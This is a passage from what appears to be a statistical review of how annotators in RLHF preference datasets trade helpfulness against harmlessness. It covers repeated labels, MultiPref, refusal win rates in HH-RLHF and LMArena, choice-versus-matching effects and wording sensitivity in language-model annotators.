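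Asking the same annotators again separates lasting disagreement from noise. If Y1 and Y2 are one person's two labels for the same pair, then

τ = Cov(Y1, Y2) = average of (Y1 × Y2) − μ².

The product Y1 × Y2 is +1 when the two labels agree and −1 when they differ. A lasting preference affects both labels, while random noise is independent each time and averages out of the product. If annotators repeat their choice 80% of the time, the average product is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and τ is 0.6 − 0.16 = 0.44. Lasting differences between people then account for about half of the labels' total variance of 0.84. τ would be zero if annotators repeated their choice only 58% of the time, which is how often two random draws from a 70/30 split agree.

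Comparing two disagreement rates gives the same result. Two different annotators disagree in 42% of cases (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and an annotator disagrees with themselves in 20%. The gap of 22 percentage points is half of τ.

Letting annotators abstain gives a direct measure of α. If 45% of annotators choose the safer response, 15% choose the other and 40% abstain, then α is 0.40 and μ is 0.30. If everyone had to choose and the undecided annotators split evenly, 65% would pick the safer response. If the undecided annotators instead favoured the safer response out of caution, the forced labels would exaggerate the population's concern about harm. Identifying all three quantities requires both repeated labels and abstentions.

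Saravanan and colleagues confirmed their theorems only on synthetic data, and real annotators may break one of the assumptions. The covariance formula requires the noise in an annotator's two labels for the same pair to be independent, but an annotator who remembers the first answer may repeat it, which makes disagreement look more lasting than it is. Researchers can reduce this problem by waiting between sessions and mixing repeated pairs with new ones.

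### Testing for different rates

Annotators can show lasting disagreement even when they share one exchange rate. Suppose all annotators have a rate of 2, but half put weights of 0.60 on helpfulness and 1.20 on harmlessness, while the other half, who are more careless, put 0.15 and 0.30. When the safer response loses two points of helpfulness and gains two of harmlessness, the careful annotators choose it 77% of the time and the careless ones 57%. This difference makes τ about 0.04.

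A better test uses pairs on which the labels split evenly. If all annotators have the same rate and see the same differences between the responses, each of them is indifferent on those pairs, however careful they are, and τ is zero. In the pair just described, 52% of annotators choose the safer response, but this combines 27% of the task-focused annotators with 77% of the cautious ones. Two different annotators would agree half the time, while annotators who labeled the pair twice would agree with themselves 63% of the time. That gives a τ of 0.25, which researchers could distinguish from zero with about 65 repeated labels on similar pairs.

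They would have to combine many pairs to do this. Saravanan and colleagues show that the simplest estimate of τ is too low by (1 − μ²) / n on average, where n is the number of anonymous labels used to estimate μ. With four labels and an even split, the bias is 0.25, enough to cancel the effect in the example. They also provide a corrected estimator.

Evidence from repeated labels is scarce. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study where people compared answers from assistants with access to memories about the user. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Ten people are too few for a precise figure, and they were judging personalisation rather than harm. But if annotators of harmful content were equally inconsistent, much of their disagreement with one another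 would be noise.

Annotators also differ in how consistent they are. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measures this in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm judgments, by dividing the variance of each participant's answers within a theme by the variance expected if that person answered at random. Most participants were more consistent than random. Their scores varied continuously, without separate clusters of good and bad annotators. Removing a few careless people would therefore not make the rest equally consistent, so an analyst should let consistency vary from person to person.

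### Best-of-three choices and many labels per person

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, ask whether analysts can recover the distribution of people's weights from all pairs together when each person labels only one pair. They use an example to prove that this is generally impossible. If half the population has certain weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights, every pair splits 50/50, as it would if nobody had any preference.

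The proof is less relevant to R than it looks, because an annotator with negative weights on both qualities would want responses to be useless and dangerous. If everyone values both qualities, that example cannot arise. But a milder version of the problem remains. Take three responses: a risky one with a helpfulness of 5 and a harmlessness of 1, a middle one with 3 and 3, and a safe one with 1 and 5. Compare the task-focused and cautious annotators with a united population in which everyone has weights of 0.5 and 0.5:

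| Choice | Two groups | United population |
|---|---|---|
| Risky over middle | 48% | 50% |
| Risky over safe | 48% | 50% |
| Middle over safe | 48% | 50% |
| Middle as the best of all three | 23% | 33% |

The pairwise choices are almost the same. Asking people to pick the best of the three responses shows the difference, because each group favours its own end of the range and few people pick the middle. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a theorem by Fox and colleagues that one such choice per person is enough to identify the distribution of weights, provided the responses vary enough and people's weights are unrelated to the responses they see. Annotators who choose their own prompts, as many chatbot users do, could violate the second condition.

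More extreme pairs can also help distinguish a divided population from a united one. If the safer response is four points less helpful and one point more harmless, 26% of the divided population would choose it, compared with 18% of the united one. But a united population could also produce the 26% share if each extra point of helpfulness mattered less to its members than the last. An analyst who infers two groups from pairwise labels alone has to assume that these diminishing returns don't explain the result.

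Chidambaram and colleagues tested best-of-three choices on simulated people with one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each person made one choice between phrases. The method they tested sorts people into types and trains a model for each type. It predicted the two opposed types' preferences with 58% accuracy each when people chose from three options, and with 52% and 55% accuracy when they chose from two. Models trained on larger datasets in which every person's type was known reached 76% and 77%. The third option helped, but with one choice per person the method still didn't recover most of the information about types.

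Analysts can also collect many pairwise labels from each person. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that this identifies a person's weights if the pairs are varied enough, but they consider it impractical for reward models, which may have thousands of weights. R depends on only two weights, but estimating them precisely would be hard in practice. A t-ratio of 4 on a helpfulness weight of 0.30 would require about 700 informative labels from one person.

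Response times are easier to collect, and they are informative because people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses them to estimate average utility when people's preferences differ. It assumes that everyone waits for the same amount of evidence before choosing, which is unlikely if some annotators are more careful than others. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids comparing fast readers with slow ones by ranking response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator. Its experiments on language models use agreement between annotators, rather than response times, as the sign of a strong preference. That would be misleading for conflict pairs, where an even split may come from two groups with strong and opposite views.

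### Different rates or different perceptions of harm

Two annotators can disagree persistently because they see different amounts of harm in the same response. Suppose everyone gives helpfulness a weight of 0.30 and harmlessness a weight of 0.60, but one group sees half as much difference in harm between responses as the outside raters do. If the analyst uses the outside ratings, that group's harmlessness weight comes out at 0.30 and its rate at 1, while everyone else's rate is 2. Using each annotator's own ratings instead gives a rate of 2 for both groups.

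Fitting the model twice, once with shared ratings and once with the annotators' own, can help explain why groups differ. If the estimated exchange rates differ between groups only with the shared ratings, the groups probably perceive harm differently. If they differ with both, the groups probably have different exchange rates. This comparison fails if annotators adjust their ratings to fit their verdicts, so it is safer to have them rate some responses in a separate session, without choosing between them.

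A developer would respond to these explanations differently. Clearer guidelines or better information might resolve disagreements about whether a response is dangerous, but would not resolve disagreements between people who agree on the danger and differ on how much helpfulness to give up to avoid it.

### MultiPref

MultiPref is the best public dataset for studying these questions. It has 10,461 pairs of responses from six language models, with overall labels and separate judgments of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair on five-point scales that included ties. Kaufmann and colleagues count 227 annotators, so each judged about 184 pairs on average.

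Annotators often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that annotators preferred different responses in about 39% of pairs, even after excluding pairs with only slight preferences. In 11% of pairs, annotators on both sides considered their choice significantly better. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that the two experts also disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that 26% of the judgments were ties, so forced choices would have hidden a good deal of indifference.

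Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the disagreements by cause. A disagreement could have several causes. In MultiPref, the most common was length (38%), followed by unclear requests, formatting, and differences between two ways of refusing (20% each). Safety was a cause in 16%. In one of these pairs, a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response said there were none and the other listed some.

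Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from personal preferences rather than mistakes. Most of the causes they list would leave R unchanged, because people can disagree about length or formatting and still make the same trade between helpfulness and harmlessness. The safety disputes are more relevant but harder to interpret. Annotators who preferred the list of ways to discipline a pet may have seen little harm in it, or may have seen the harm and valued the answer more. Reading the responses can suggest why people might disagree, but it can't show whether the same annotators would repeat their choices.

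Pan and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Annotators' overall labels fit their own component judgments much better than other people's. Their own judgments fit better for 73 of 80 annotators, and the other seven showed no difference. Much of the disagreement about which response is better therefore accompanies disagreement about how helpful, truthful or harmless the responses are. This could be because annotators perceive the responses differently or because they adjust their ratings to fit their verdicts.

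Annotators in the study also rarely saw the same trade-off. Pan and colleagues selected 300 pairs in which one annotator had judged each response better on at least one of the three qualities. In only 23 of these pairs did all four annotators agree on which response was better on each quality. In the other 277, at least one annotator saw a different conflict or none.

Those 23 pairs come closest to isolating different rates, since everyone agreed on what each response did better. In seven of them, annotators still chose different responses overall. In four of those seven, people who had given identical component scores, including how much better each response was, made opposite choices. Annotators made no opposite choices in another 50 pairs where all four agreed that there was no conflict. Disagreement thus appeared only where people had to make a trade-off, as one would expect if their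 rates differed.

Noise could produce the same result, however. If every annotator had a 90% chance of choosing the same response in each conflict pair, at least one of the four would choose the other response in 34% of pairs, or about eight of the 23. The logit model also predicts more noise in conflict pairs than in easy ones, because the advantages partly cancel. Some of the conflicts may also have involved truthfulness rather than harmlessness. Having the same annotators judge the 23 pairs again would help separate noise from lasting differences, but estimating any one annotator's rate would take more pairs.

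Annotators' disagreement about individual pairs may have little effect on averages. *Whose Gold?* found that the six models ranked in the same order under the experts' labels and the crowdworkers' labels on pairs where each group was unanimous. That doesn't establish that experts and crowdworkers have the same R, because a model that is both more helpful and less harmful than another will rank higher at any exchange rate.

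### The drop in agreement in Safe RLHF

Crowdworkers in the study by Dai and colleagues agreed on 67–69% of the separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels but on only 61.65% of the overall ones. Agreement would fall even if everybody had the same exchange rate, so the drop doesn't show that their rates differ.

In a conflict pair, the advantages of the two responses partly cancel, so annotators with identical weights may be close to indifferent and choose almost at random. Suppose two annotators agree 70% of the time when one response is better on both qualities, and 50% of the time in conflict pairs. If 42% of pairs contain a conflict, overall agreement is

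0.58 × 70% + 0.42 × 50% = 61.6%,

almost exactly the reported figure, with no differences in rates at all. The correlations between helpfulness and harmlessness in related datasets make a conflict rate of this size quite plausible.

Different exchange rates or a more confusing question could produce the same drop. Repeated labels would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose the crowdworkers had repeated their own overall choices 68% of the time, like the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. The gap between 68% and 61.65% would then imply a τ of about 0.13, out of a maximum of about 0.77. Most of the variation would be noise, and the rest could come from different perceptions as well as different rates.

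### Demographic and cultural differences

If rates differ between countries or social groups, a developer who recruits annotators in one place will train a chatbot on that place's trade-off. In *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that safety labels from demographically diverse annotators contradicted one another and that the usual ways of combining the labels did not remove the contradictions. Labels also varied with combinations of demographic characteristics, so comparing, say, all women with all men can hide differences between women of different backgrounds.

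These findings show that groups can judge safety differently, but not that they have different exchange rates, because labeling a response's safety doesn't require annotators to trade away any helpfulness. A group that calls more responses unsafe might have a high R, or it might notice risks that other people miss. In the second case, its members could prefer more cautious responses even with the same R as everyone else.

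Chidambaram and colleagues used survey answers from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan to simulate 1,500 people, who each expressed 32 preferences on questions about politics, religion and economics. A method that inferred groups from these preferences predicted British and Pakistani answers better than a single model did, by 2.9 and 1.3 percentage points, but Indonesian and Mexican answers worse, by 1.7 and 0.7 points. The survey questions involved no chatbot responses, so the results are only weak evidence about R. They do show that allowing for groups does not always improve predictions for every group, even when the groups really differ.

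Existing preference datasets have other limitations. PRISM recruited people from many countries, but each participant rated responses in their own conversations. As *Whose Gold?* points out, no two participants judged the same item, so national differences in the labels may partly reflect differences in what people asked. HUMAINE divides its American and British participants into six groups by country and age, but it doesn't identify individual participants. Only 238 of its comparisons set safety alone against everything else, or about 40 per group, which is too few to estimate six rates with any precision.

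A study to test this would show the same conflict pairs to people from several countries, in random order, and vary how much helpfulness each safer response loses. Participants would rate the responses in one session and choose between them in another. Researchers would also need to check the translations, because a refusal that sounds polite in one language may sound rude in another, and annotators would react to the tone.

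### Estimating individual rates from few labels

Few annotators label enough conflict pairs to give a reliable estimate of their own exchange rate. Pan and colleagues looked for up to eight conflict pairs from each of 80 MultiPref annotators but found only 225 in total, and 13 annotators had none. Estimating a separate rate for each annotator would therefore give very unstable results, while assuming they all share one rate would hide real differences.

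Partial pooling is a compromise. It estimates how much annotators differ as a group, then moves each person's estimate towards the group average, further if that person has given fewer labels. For a single weight, the calculation is

partially pooled estimate = k × own estimate + (1 − k) × group average,

k = variance between annotators / (variance between annotators + own standard error²).

Suppose the harmlessness weight averages 0.60 across annotators with a standard deviation of 0.30, and one annotator's own labels suggest a weight of 1.20. If the harmlessness differences have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated with the helpfulness differences, the squared standard error is roughly 4 divided by the number of labels:

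| Labels from this annotator | Own standard error | k | Partially pooled weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.15 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 1.09 |

An estimate based on three labels is almost entirely the group average, so it reveals very little about the annotator, while one based on 200 mostly reflects the annotator's own choices.

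The variance between annotators also has to be estimated from the data. The individual estimates vary more than the annotators do, because each estimate contains sampling error. If annotators with 50 labels each have estimates with a standard deviation of 0.41, the variance is 0.17, of which about 0.08 is sampling error. The remaining 0.09 corresponds to a true standard deviation of 0.30. If sampling error accounts for all the variance, the data provide no evidence that annotators differ, though there may be too few labels to detect a difference.

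A mixed logit does all this in one step for both weights. As with batches of labels, an analyst should pool the weights rather than the separately estimated rates. The analyst should also report an interval for each annotator's rate, because an annotator who never accepts a more harmful response will appear to have an ordinary rate if they labelled only a few pairs.

Moving everyone towards one average can also hide separate groups. With task-focused and cautious annotators, the average weights of 0.60 and 0.65 match no annotator's weights, yet the estimates for annotators with few labels would end up close to them. If the analyst knows relevant traits of the annotators, such as country or expertise, the model can use a different average for each group. Otherwise, it can estimate the groups from the labels, provided enough people have labelled enough conflict pairs.

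Adding annotators usually helps more than collecting extra labels from existing ones when comparing groups, too. With 20 annotators per country and 50 labels each, the difference between two countries' average harmlessness weights would have a standard error of about 0.13. Doubling the labels per person would reduce it to 0.11, and doubling the number of people would reduce it to 0.09. But researchers need many labels from the same people, including some repeated pairs, to find out whether individuals within a country have different rates.

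## Whether the rate holds across prompts, datasets and question formats

A developer who has estimated an exchange rate of 2 from one set of labels can use it for new kinds of request, or alongside labels from another dataset, only if annotators there would also give up about two points of helpfulness for a point of harmlessness. Annotators who accept a slightly risky answer about household chemicals may insist on safety when the user asks about poisons. They may also weigh the two qualities differently when the labelling question has a different format.

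### Testing for a change in the rate

An analyst can let the weights depend on the type of prompt. Let D be 1 for dangerous prompts and 0 for everyday ones:

log-odds of choosing A over B = (bH + cH × D) × helpfulness difference + (bS + cS × D) × harmlessness difference.

The interaction terms cH and cS measure how much each weight changes on dangerous prompts. The rate is bS / bH for everyday prompts and (bS + cS) / (bH + cH) for dangerous ones.

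An interaction can be significant even when the rate hasn't changed, because annotators may choose more consistently on one type of prompt, which multiplies both weights by the same factor. The table starts from the weights in the invented example. Its last column gives the predicted share of annotators who choose a response that is one point more harmless and three points less helpful.

| What happens on dangerous prompts | bH | bS | Rate | Share choosing the safer response |
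|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2 | 43% |
| Choices become twice as consistent | 0.60 | 1.20 | 2 | 35% |
| Harmlessness matters twice as much | 0.30 | 1.20 | 4 | 57% |
| Helpfulness matters half as much | 0.15 | 0.60 | 4 | 54% |

An analyst who tested only the harmlessness interaction would be wrong about the rate in two of these three changes. In the second row, the harmlessness weight doubles but the rate stays at 2. In the last row, the rate doubles but the harmlessness weight stays the same.

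A better test compares two fits. The first gives each type of prompt its own two weights. The second gives both types one shared rate but separate helpfulness weights, so that consistency can still differ. If the first fit's log-likelihood exceeds the second's by more than 1.92, the analyst can reject a shared rate at the 5% level (assuming independent labels, as before).

With 370 pairs of each type and estimates as precise as those in the example, the logarithm of each rate has a standard error of about 0.35, and the difference between the two logarithms has a standard error of 0.49. Doubling the rate changes its logarithm by 0.69, which is only 1.4 standard errors of the difference. The test would need about 1,500 pairs of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

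Even a clear difference in rates may not come from a difference in the annotators' values. In the earlier example where utility depends on the logarithm of helpfulness, the rate rises with a response's helpfulness. If refusals make the responses to dangerous prompts less helpful on average, a linear model will give a lower rate for those prompts, even though the same preferences produced all the labels. Raters may also use the harmlessness scale differently when every response is somewhat risky.

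Estimated rates can differ between settings for two reasons. Annotators may trade helpfulness against harmlessness differently depending on the request, the instructions or the form of the question, or they may trade the same way everywhere but see a different mix of pairs. Comparing pairs with the same ratings in both settings helps to separate these explanations, if raters use the scales consistently.

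### Which principle wins a conflict

Buyl and colleagues studied how people choose when principles conflict, using PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. They used 21 principles rather than two qualities, including "be helpful", "avoid harm" and "protect free speech". The principles came from an earlier project on rules for chatbots. GPT-4o judged which response in each pair followed a given principle better, and could answer that neither did. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders and dropped the few cases where the order changed the judgment.

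In 15–20% of the pairs, some principles favoured one response and some the other. For every two principles, the researchers counted how often the human label matched each one when the two favoured different responses. They then summarised these win rates with one priority score per principle, much as chess ratings summarise the results of many games. A principle that scores one point higher than another should match the label in about 73% of their conflicts.

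In HH-RLHF, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty had the highest priority, while being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech had the lowest. This is unsurprising because the workers were asked to judge harm. No principle took priority in all its conflicts. This is only weak evidence that annotators don't follow absolute rules, because the labels combine many people's choices and GPT-4o's mistakes would hide a rule that someone did follow.

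For PKU-SafeRLHF, Buyl and colleagues ranked 21 principles separately from the overall, helpfulness and safety labels. The overall ranking put 25.6% of the 210 possible pairs of principles in the opposite order from the helpfulness ranking, and 32.1% in the opposite order from the safety ranking, with standard errors of 4.3 and 3.9 points. That is about 54 and 67 pairs. These percentages do not measure the share of responses on which the labels differ. Buyl and colleagues infer that the overall labels put helpfulness first, but a gap of 6.5 points is weak evidence with standard errors of about 4 points.

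When helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, the win rate depends on how much the responses differ on each quality as well as on the exchange rate, so the two rates shouldn't be treated as the same. With the weights from the example, a response that is one point more harmless wins 57% of the time if it is one point less helpful, but only 43% if it is three points less helpful. The same annotators could therefore appear to prioritize either quality, depending on which pairs are in the dataset.

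The ratio of two priority scores is also not meaningful, because only the differences between scores affect the predictions. Scores of 3 and 1 give the same predictions as scores of 12 and 10, although the first ratio is 3 and the second is 1.2.

Noise also makes the two datasets hard to compare. When all the principles with a preference agreed, the human label still contradicted them in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF and in 14.4% for the overall labels in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call such labels arbitrary, though some may reflect GPT-4o's errors or qualities that the principles leave out. Whatever its cause, more noise pulls win rates towards 50% even if the exchange rate is the same.

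### Refusals in HH-RLHF and LMArena

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to find the relevant qualities instead of choosing them in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each pair of responses using a few of 32 recurring differences. A language model then described each difference in words, such as "refuses user's request". The researchers estimated how each difference affected a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

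In HH-RLHF, engaging with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing them lowered a response's win rate by 14 percentage points. In PKU-SafeRLHF, fulfilling a harmful request lowered it by 34 points. But in LMArena, a public site formerly called Chatbot Arena, *refusing* lowered the win rate by 31 points, the largest difference found there. Each figure is the gap between the win rate of responses that show the behavior and that of the responses they were paired with, so refusals won about 57% of these pairs in HH-RLHF, 67% in PKU-SafeRLHF and 35% in LMArena.

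These results may reflect very different exchange rates. Crowdworkers in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF had instructions to look for harm, while visitors to LMArena write their own requests and presumably want them fulfilled. But the results could also differ under a single rate, because a refusal's win rate depends on how much harmlessness it gains and how much helpfulness it loses. With weights of 0.30 on helpfulness and 0.60 on harmlessness, a refusal that gains two points of harmlessness and loses two of helpfulness wins 65% of the time, while one that gains half a point of harmlessness and loses three of helpfulness wins 35%. The same annotators, with a constant rate of 2, could therefore prefer refusals in a dataset of dangerous requests and reject them in a dataset of mildly improper ones.

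Movva and colleagues looked at the LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. The refusals were mostly appropriate and people still chose the other response, so needless refusals can't explain the whole result. However, the examples in their paper are mostly lewd or grotesque stories, which voters may not have considered harmful, whereas the HH-RLHF feature concerns violence and crime. The two datasets differ in their annotators, instructions and requests, and we can't tell from the win rates how much each difference contributed.

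A fairly small number of pairs can determine what a reward model learns about this trade-off. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the strongest refusal feature, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%). Its performance on other tests didn't get worse. An estimate of R from LMArena would probably depend heavily on whether the sample included such pairs.

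### Why the coefficients cannot simply be divided

In Movva and colleagues' results, the ratio of a safety feature's effect to a helpfulness feature's effect in the same dataset is not a reliable estimate of the rate. They estimated each effect in a separate regression, with length as the only control, so the coefficient for refusing includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany a refusal, such as vagueness or a moralising tone. They also standardised the features, so a unit is one standard deviation in that particular dataset. And because a refusal changes both helpfulness and harmlessness, its coefficient already mixes the two weights that an analyst would need to separate.

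They also estimated annotator-specific weights in Community Alignment, a dataset in which many people labelled enough conversations to allow it. They fitted a regression for each annotator, then estimated how much the true weights varied after allowing for sampling error:

| Feature | Average weight | Standard deviation across annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 |
| Concrete, practical suggestions | 0.39 | 0.22 |
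| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 |

Differences in consistency would produce some of this variation even if everyone had the same tastes. If the most careful annotators had weights three times as large as the most careless ones, the weight on practical suggestions might well vary by 0.22. But carelessness multiplies an annotator's weights by a positive factor, so it can't turn a dislike into a liking. The researchers estimate that 18% of annotators preferred prose to lists while most preferred lists, and that difference must reflect taste.

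The same reasoning applies to their test for demographic groups, which checks whether letting one weight differ between groups improves the fit. A group that chose more consistently on everything would pass this test even if it traded qualities against each other at the same rate as other groups. To test whether R differs between groups, an analyst would have to put helpfulness and harmlessness in one model and compare the ratio of their weights across groups, as in the comparison of everyday and dangerous prompts.

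### UltraFeedback's labels and doctors' choices

*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) examines which trade-off UltraFeedback's labels contain. The dataset's raw scores cover helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and developers often use a version that reduces these scores to one chosen and one rejected response. The paper re-scored 500 random pairs with three reward models. Scores from two general-purpose models matched the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. Scores from the third, which was trained on safety judgments, matched on only 45.2%, slightly but significantly less than chance.

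The study interprets this as evidence that the labels encode a particular balance between helpfulness and safety. The labels do seem to favour helpfulness, but they are weak evidence of how much harmlessness anyone would give up for it. None of the four raw scores measures harmlessness, so the labels were produced without weighing it against anything. If the underlying scores are roughly bell-shaped, agreement of 45.2% implies a correlation of only about −0.15 between the labels and safety. That could arise simply because more helpful answers tended to be slightly riskier.

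Clinical data are closer to what is needed to estimate R. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed data from a platform where clinicians compared two answers to a medical question and scored both from −2 to +2 on harmlessness, accuracy and other criteria. In 46.0% of about 5,200 comparisons, clinicians scored the answer they chose no higher on harmlessness than the one they rejected. The researchers conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety.

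Most of those cases were ties, however. The chosen answer scored strictly lower on harmlessness in 4.0% of comparisons, the same in 42.0%, and higher in 54.0%. So when clinicians scored the two answers differently on harmlessness, they chose the safer one 93% of the time. Ties give no information about how clinicians would trade safety for anything else. The 93% doesn't prove a high exchange rate either, because the safer answer was probably better in other ways too in many of these pairs, and clinicians may have adjusted their scores to fit their choice.

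Elhassan and colleagues also compared how well different groups of ratings predicted the choices. They used a pseudo-R², a measure of fit that is 0 for a model with no useful predictors and approaches 1 as its predictions become perfect. Accuracy and harmlessness gave 0.551, length, clarity and completeness gave 0.588, and all the features together gave 0.731. They call the second group "surface" features, but clarity and completeness are a large part of what most people mean by helpfulness. The two groups also overlap heavily, since adding either one to the other raises the pseudo-R² by less than 0.2.

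The researchers then expressed each group's contribution as a share of the total. The share for accuracy and harmlessness was 48.3% overall, but 42.2% in surgery and 33.6% in urology. These shares depend partly on how much the answers vary, so the lower figure in urology doesn't necessarily mean that urologists care less about safety. Suppose all clinicians have weights of 0.30 on helpfulness and 0.60 on harmlessness, and the two differences are uncorrelated and equally spread. Harmlessness then accounts for 80% of the variation in utility that the ratings explain. If harmlessness differences are half as large in another specialty, its share there falls to 50%, although the rate is still 2. Elhassan and colleagues report no coefficients, so the mix of answers in each specialty could account for the whole pattern.

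### Choosing and matching

Psychologists have known for decades that the form of a question can change the apparent exchange rate. The classic demonstration is *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), by Tversky, Sattath and Slovic. They told participants that about 600 people died in traffic accidents in Israel each year and described two programmes to reduce the number:

| Programme | Expected deaths per year | Annual cost |
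|---|---|---|
| X | 500 | $55 million |
| Y | 570 | $12 million |

Programme X saves 70 more lives than the other programme and costs $43 million more, or about $614,000 per additional life saved. When participants chose between the two, roughly two thirds picked X, which implies that those participants valued a life at more than $614,000.

Other participants did a matching task, in which they saw the same table with one number missing and filled in a value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Someone who put the cost of X at $40 million, for instance, was willing to pay an extra $28 million to save 70 more lives, or $400,000 each, and so should prefer Y at the original prices. By this measure, only about 4% favoured X.

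The researchers called this the prominence effect, meaning that the more important attribute carries more weight in choices than in matching. They attribute it to people looking for an easily defended reason when they choose, such as "it saves more lives." Matching forces people to consider amounts, so they can't answer just by pointing to the more important attribute.

An annotator could also do a matching task. Suppose response A scores 5 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, and response B is one point more harmless. The annotator says how helpful B would have to be for the two to be equally good. An answer of 3 means the annotator would give up two points of helpfulness for one point of harmlessness. One answer gives a rate directly, without dividing one estimated weight by another.

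Overall labels should give a higher R than matching if harmlessness is the more prominent quality, and a lower R if helpfulness is. Instructions can probably affect which quality is more prominent, for example by telling annotators to reject anything illegal. The unit of the answer may also matter, because people tend to give extra weight to the attribute they answer in. Asking for an answer in helpfulness points could therefore lower the rate, and asking for harmlessness points could raise it.

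*QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) presents an algorithm that combines pairwise choices with matching questions, called indifference adjustments. Burnat cites a study of 83 roofing professionals in which adjustments took only about 15% more time and effort than choices. The algorithm asks whichever question is expected to give more information for the effort it takes. On an easy test problem, 80% of its questions were pairwise choices, and on a hard one, 35% were adjustments.

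Burnat's model uses the same weights for choice and matching questions. That assumption held in his experiments because he simulated the decision-makers from the same model. If real annotators had a rate of 4 in choice questions and 2 in matching questions, the combined estimate would fall between the two and shift as the algorithm changed its mix of questions. Fitting a separate rate for each format would show whether the rates differ.

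The prominence effect also complicates the earlier proposal to compare ordinary labels with stated strengths of preference. Naming an amount, as labellers did for Whitfill and Slocum, is more like matching than choice. If those amounts implied a different R from the overall labels, the labels wouldn't necessarily be wrong, because people may have one rate for choosing and another for naming an amount. A developer would then have to decide which rate a chatbot should follow.

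### Annotators who answer the same question differently

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for annotators who had rated the same or nearly the same content more than once, to see how often people construct their preferences on the spot. In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs of ratings (20%) differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

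PluriHarms compared ratings of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. On three such pairs, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave the maximum harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to do much the same while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

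Annotators with above-average inconsistency also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the others, and removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results in a particular direction. Some of the pattern may be an artifact of the rating scale, though. Anyone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, and random answers average about 50, which looks lenient if most of the prompts are dangerous.

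These results concern ratings, not choices between responses, so they don't show that annotators trade helpfulness for harmlessness inconsistently. But an analyst puts such ratings into the logit model, and if wording moves harm ratings by 30 points, some of the apparent differences in harmlessness between responses are differences in phrasing. Random errors of this kind lower the estimated rate. Consistent reactions to wording are worse because averaging over more raters doesn't remove them.

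Ghafouri and colleagues also mention preference reversals, in which people choose A over B but give B the higher rating. When this happens, a rate that combines ratings from one task with choices from another doesn't fully describe either task.

### Wording and language models as annotators

Language models now label many preference pairs, alone or together with people, and their answers can depend on details that no human would notice. Mohammadi's *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024, since rewritten with 2026 models) tests this with simple choices. In one question, flight A costs $200 and takes five hours, and flight B costs $350 and takes two. Flight B saves three hours for an extra $150, or $50 an hour.

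Meta's model Muse Glimmer chose the cheaper flight with a probability of 0.438, which rose to 0.531 after Mohammadi inserted four invisible characters into the prompt. Taken at face value, this change means that the model's implied value of an hour fell from above $50 to below $50. For Google's Gemma 4 12B, adding five blank lines lowered the probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.593.

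Such a shift could have three causes, and only one of them is a change in the exchange rate. The blank lines reduced Gemma's log-odds of choosing flight A from about 2.4 to 0.4. They might have made the model value time more, made it less sensitive to both time and money, or given it a tendency to answer "B". Reduced sensitivity cancels in the ratio, and a tendency to answer "B" doesn't affect the estimated rate if the analyst shows each pair in both orders. Reduced sensitivity can't fully explain Muse Glimmer's shift, because its more likely answer changed, but a tendency to answer "A" could.

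Mohammadi's 16 flight questions can't show whether the rate changes with the wording, and he doesn't use them to estimate a value of time. Only two involve a real trade-off, and those two are mirror images with the same price of $50 an hour. Testing for a change would require several prices under each wording.

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* fits logit models to language models' choices between hotel rooms, estimates what they would pay for each feature, and compares the results with a human benchmark. The choices were highly sensitive to positive descriptions of the features. Some of this effect may be reasonable, because a more attractive description can change what a buyer reasonably expects of the room.

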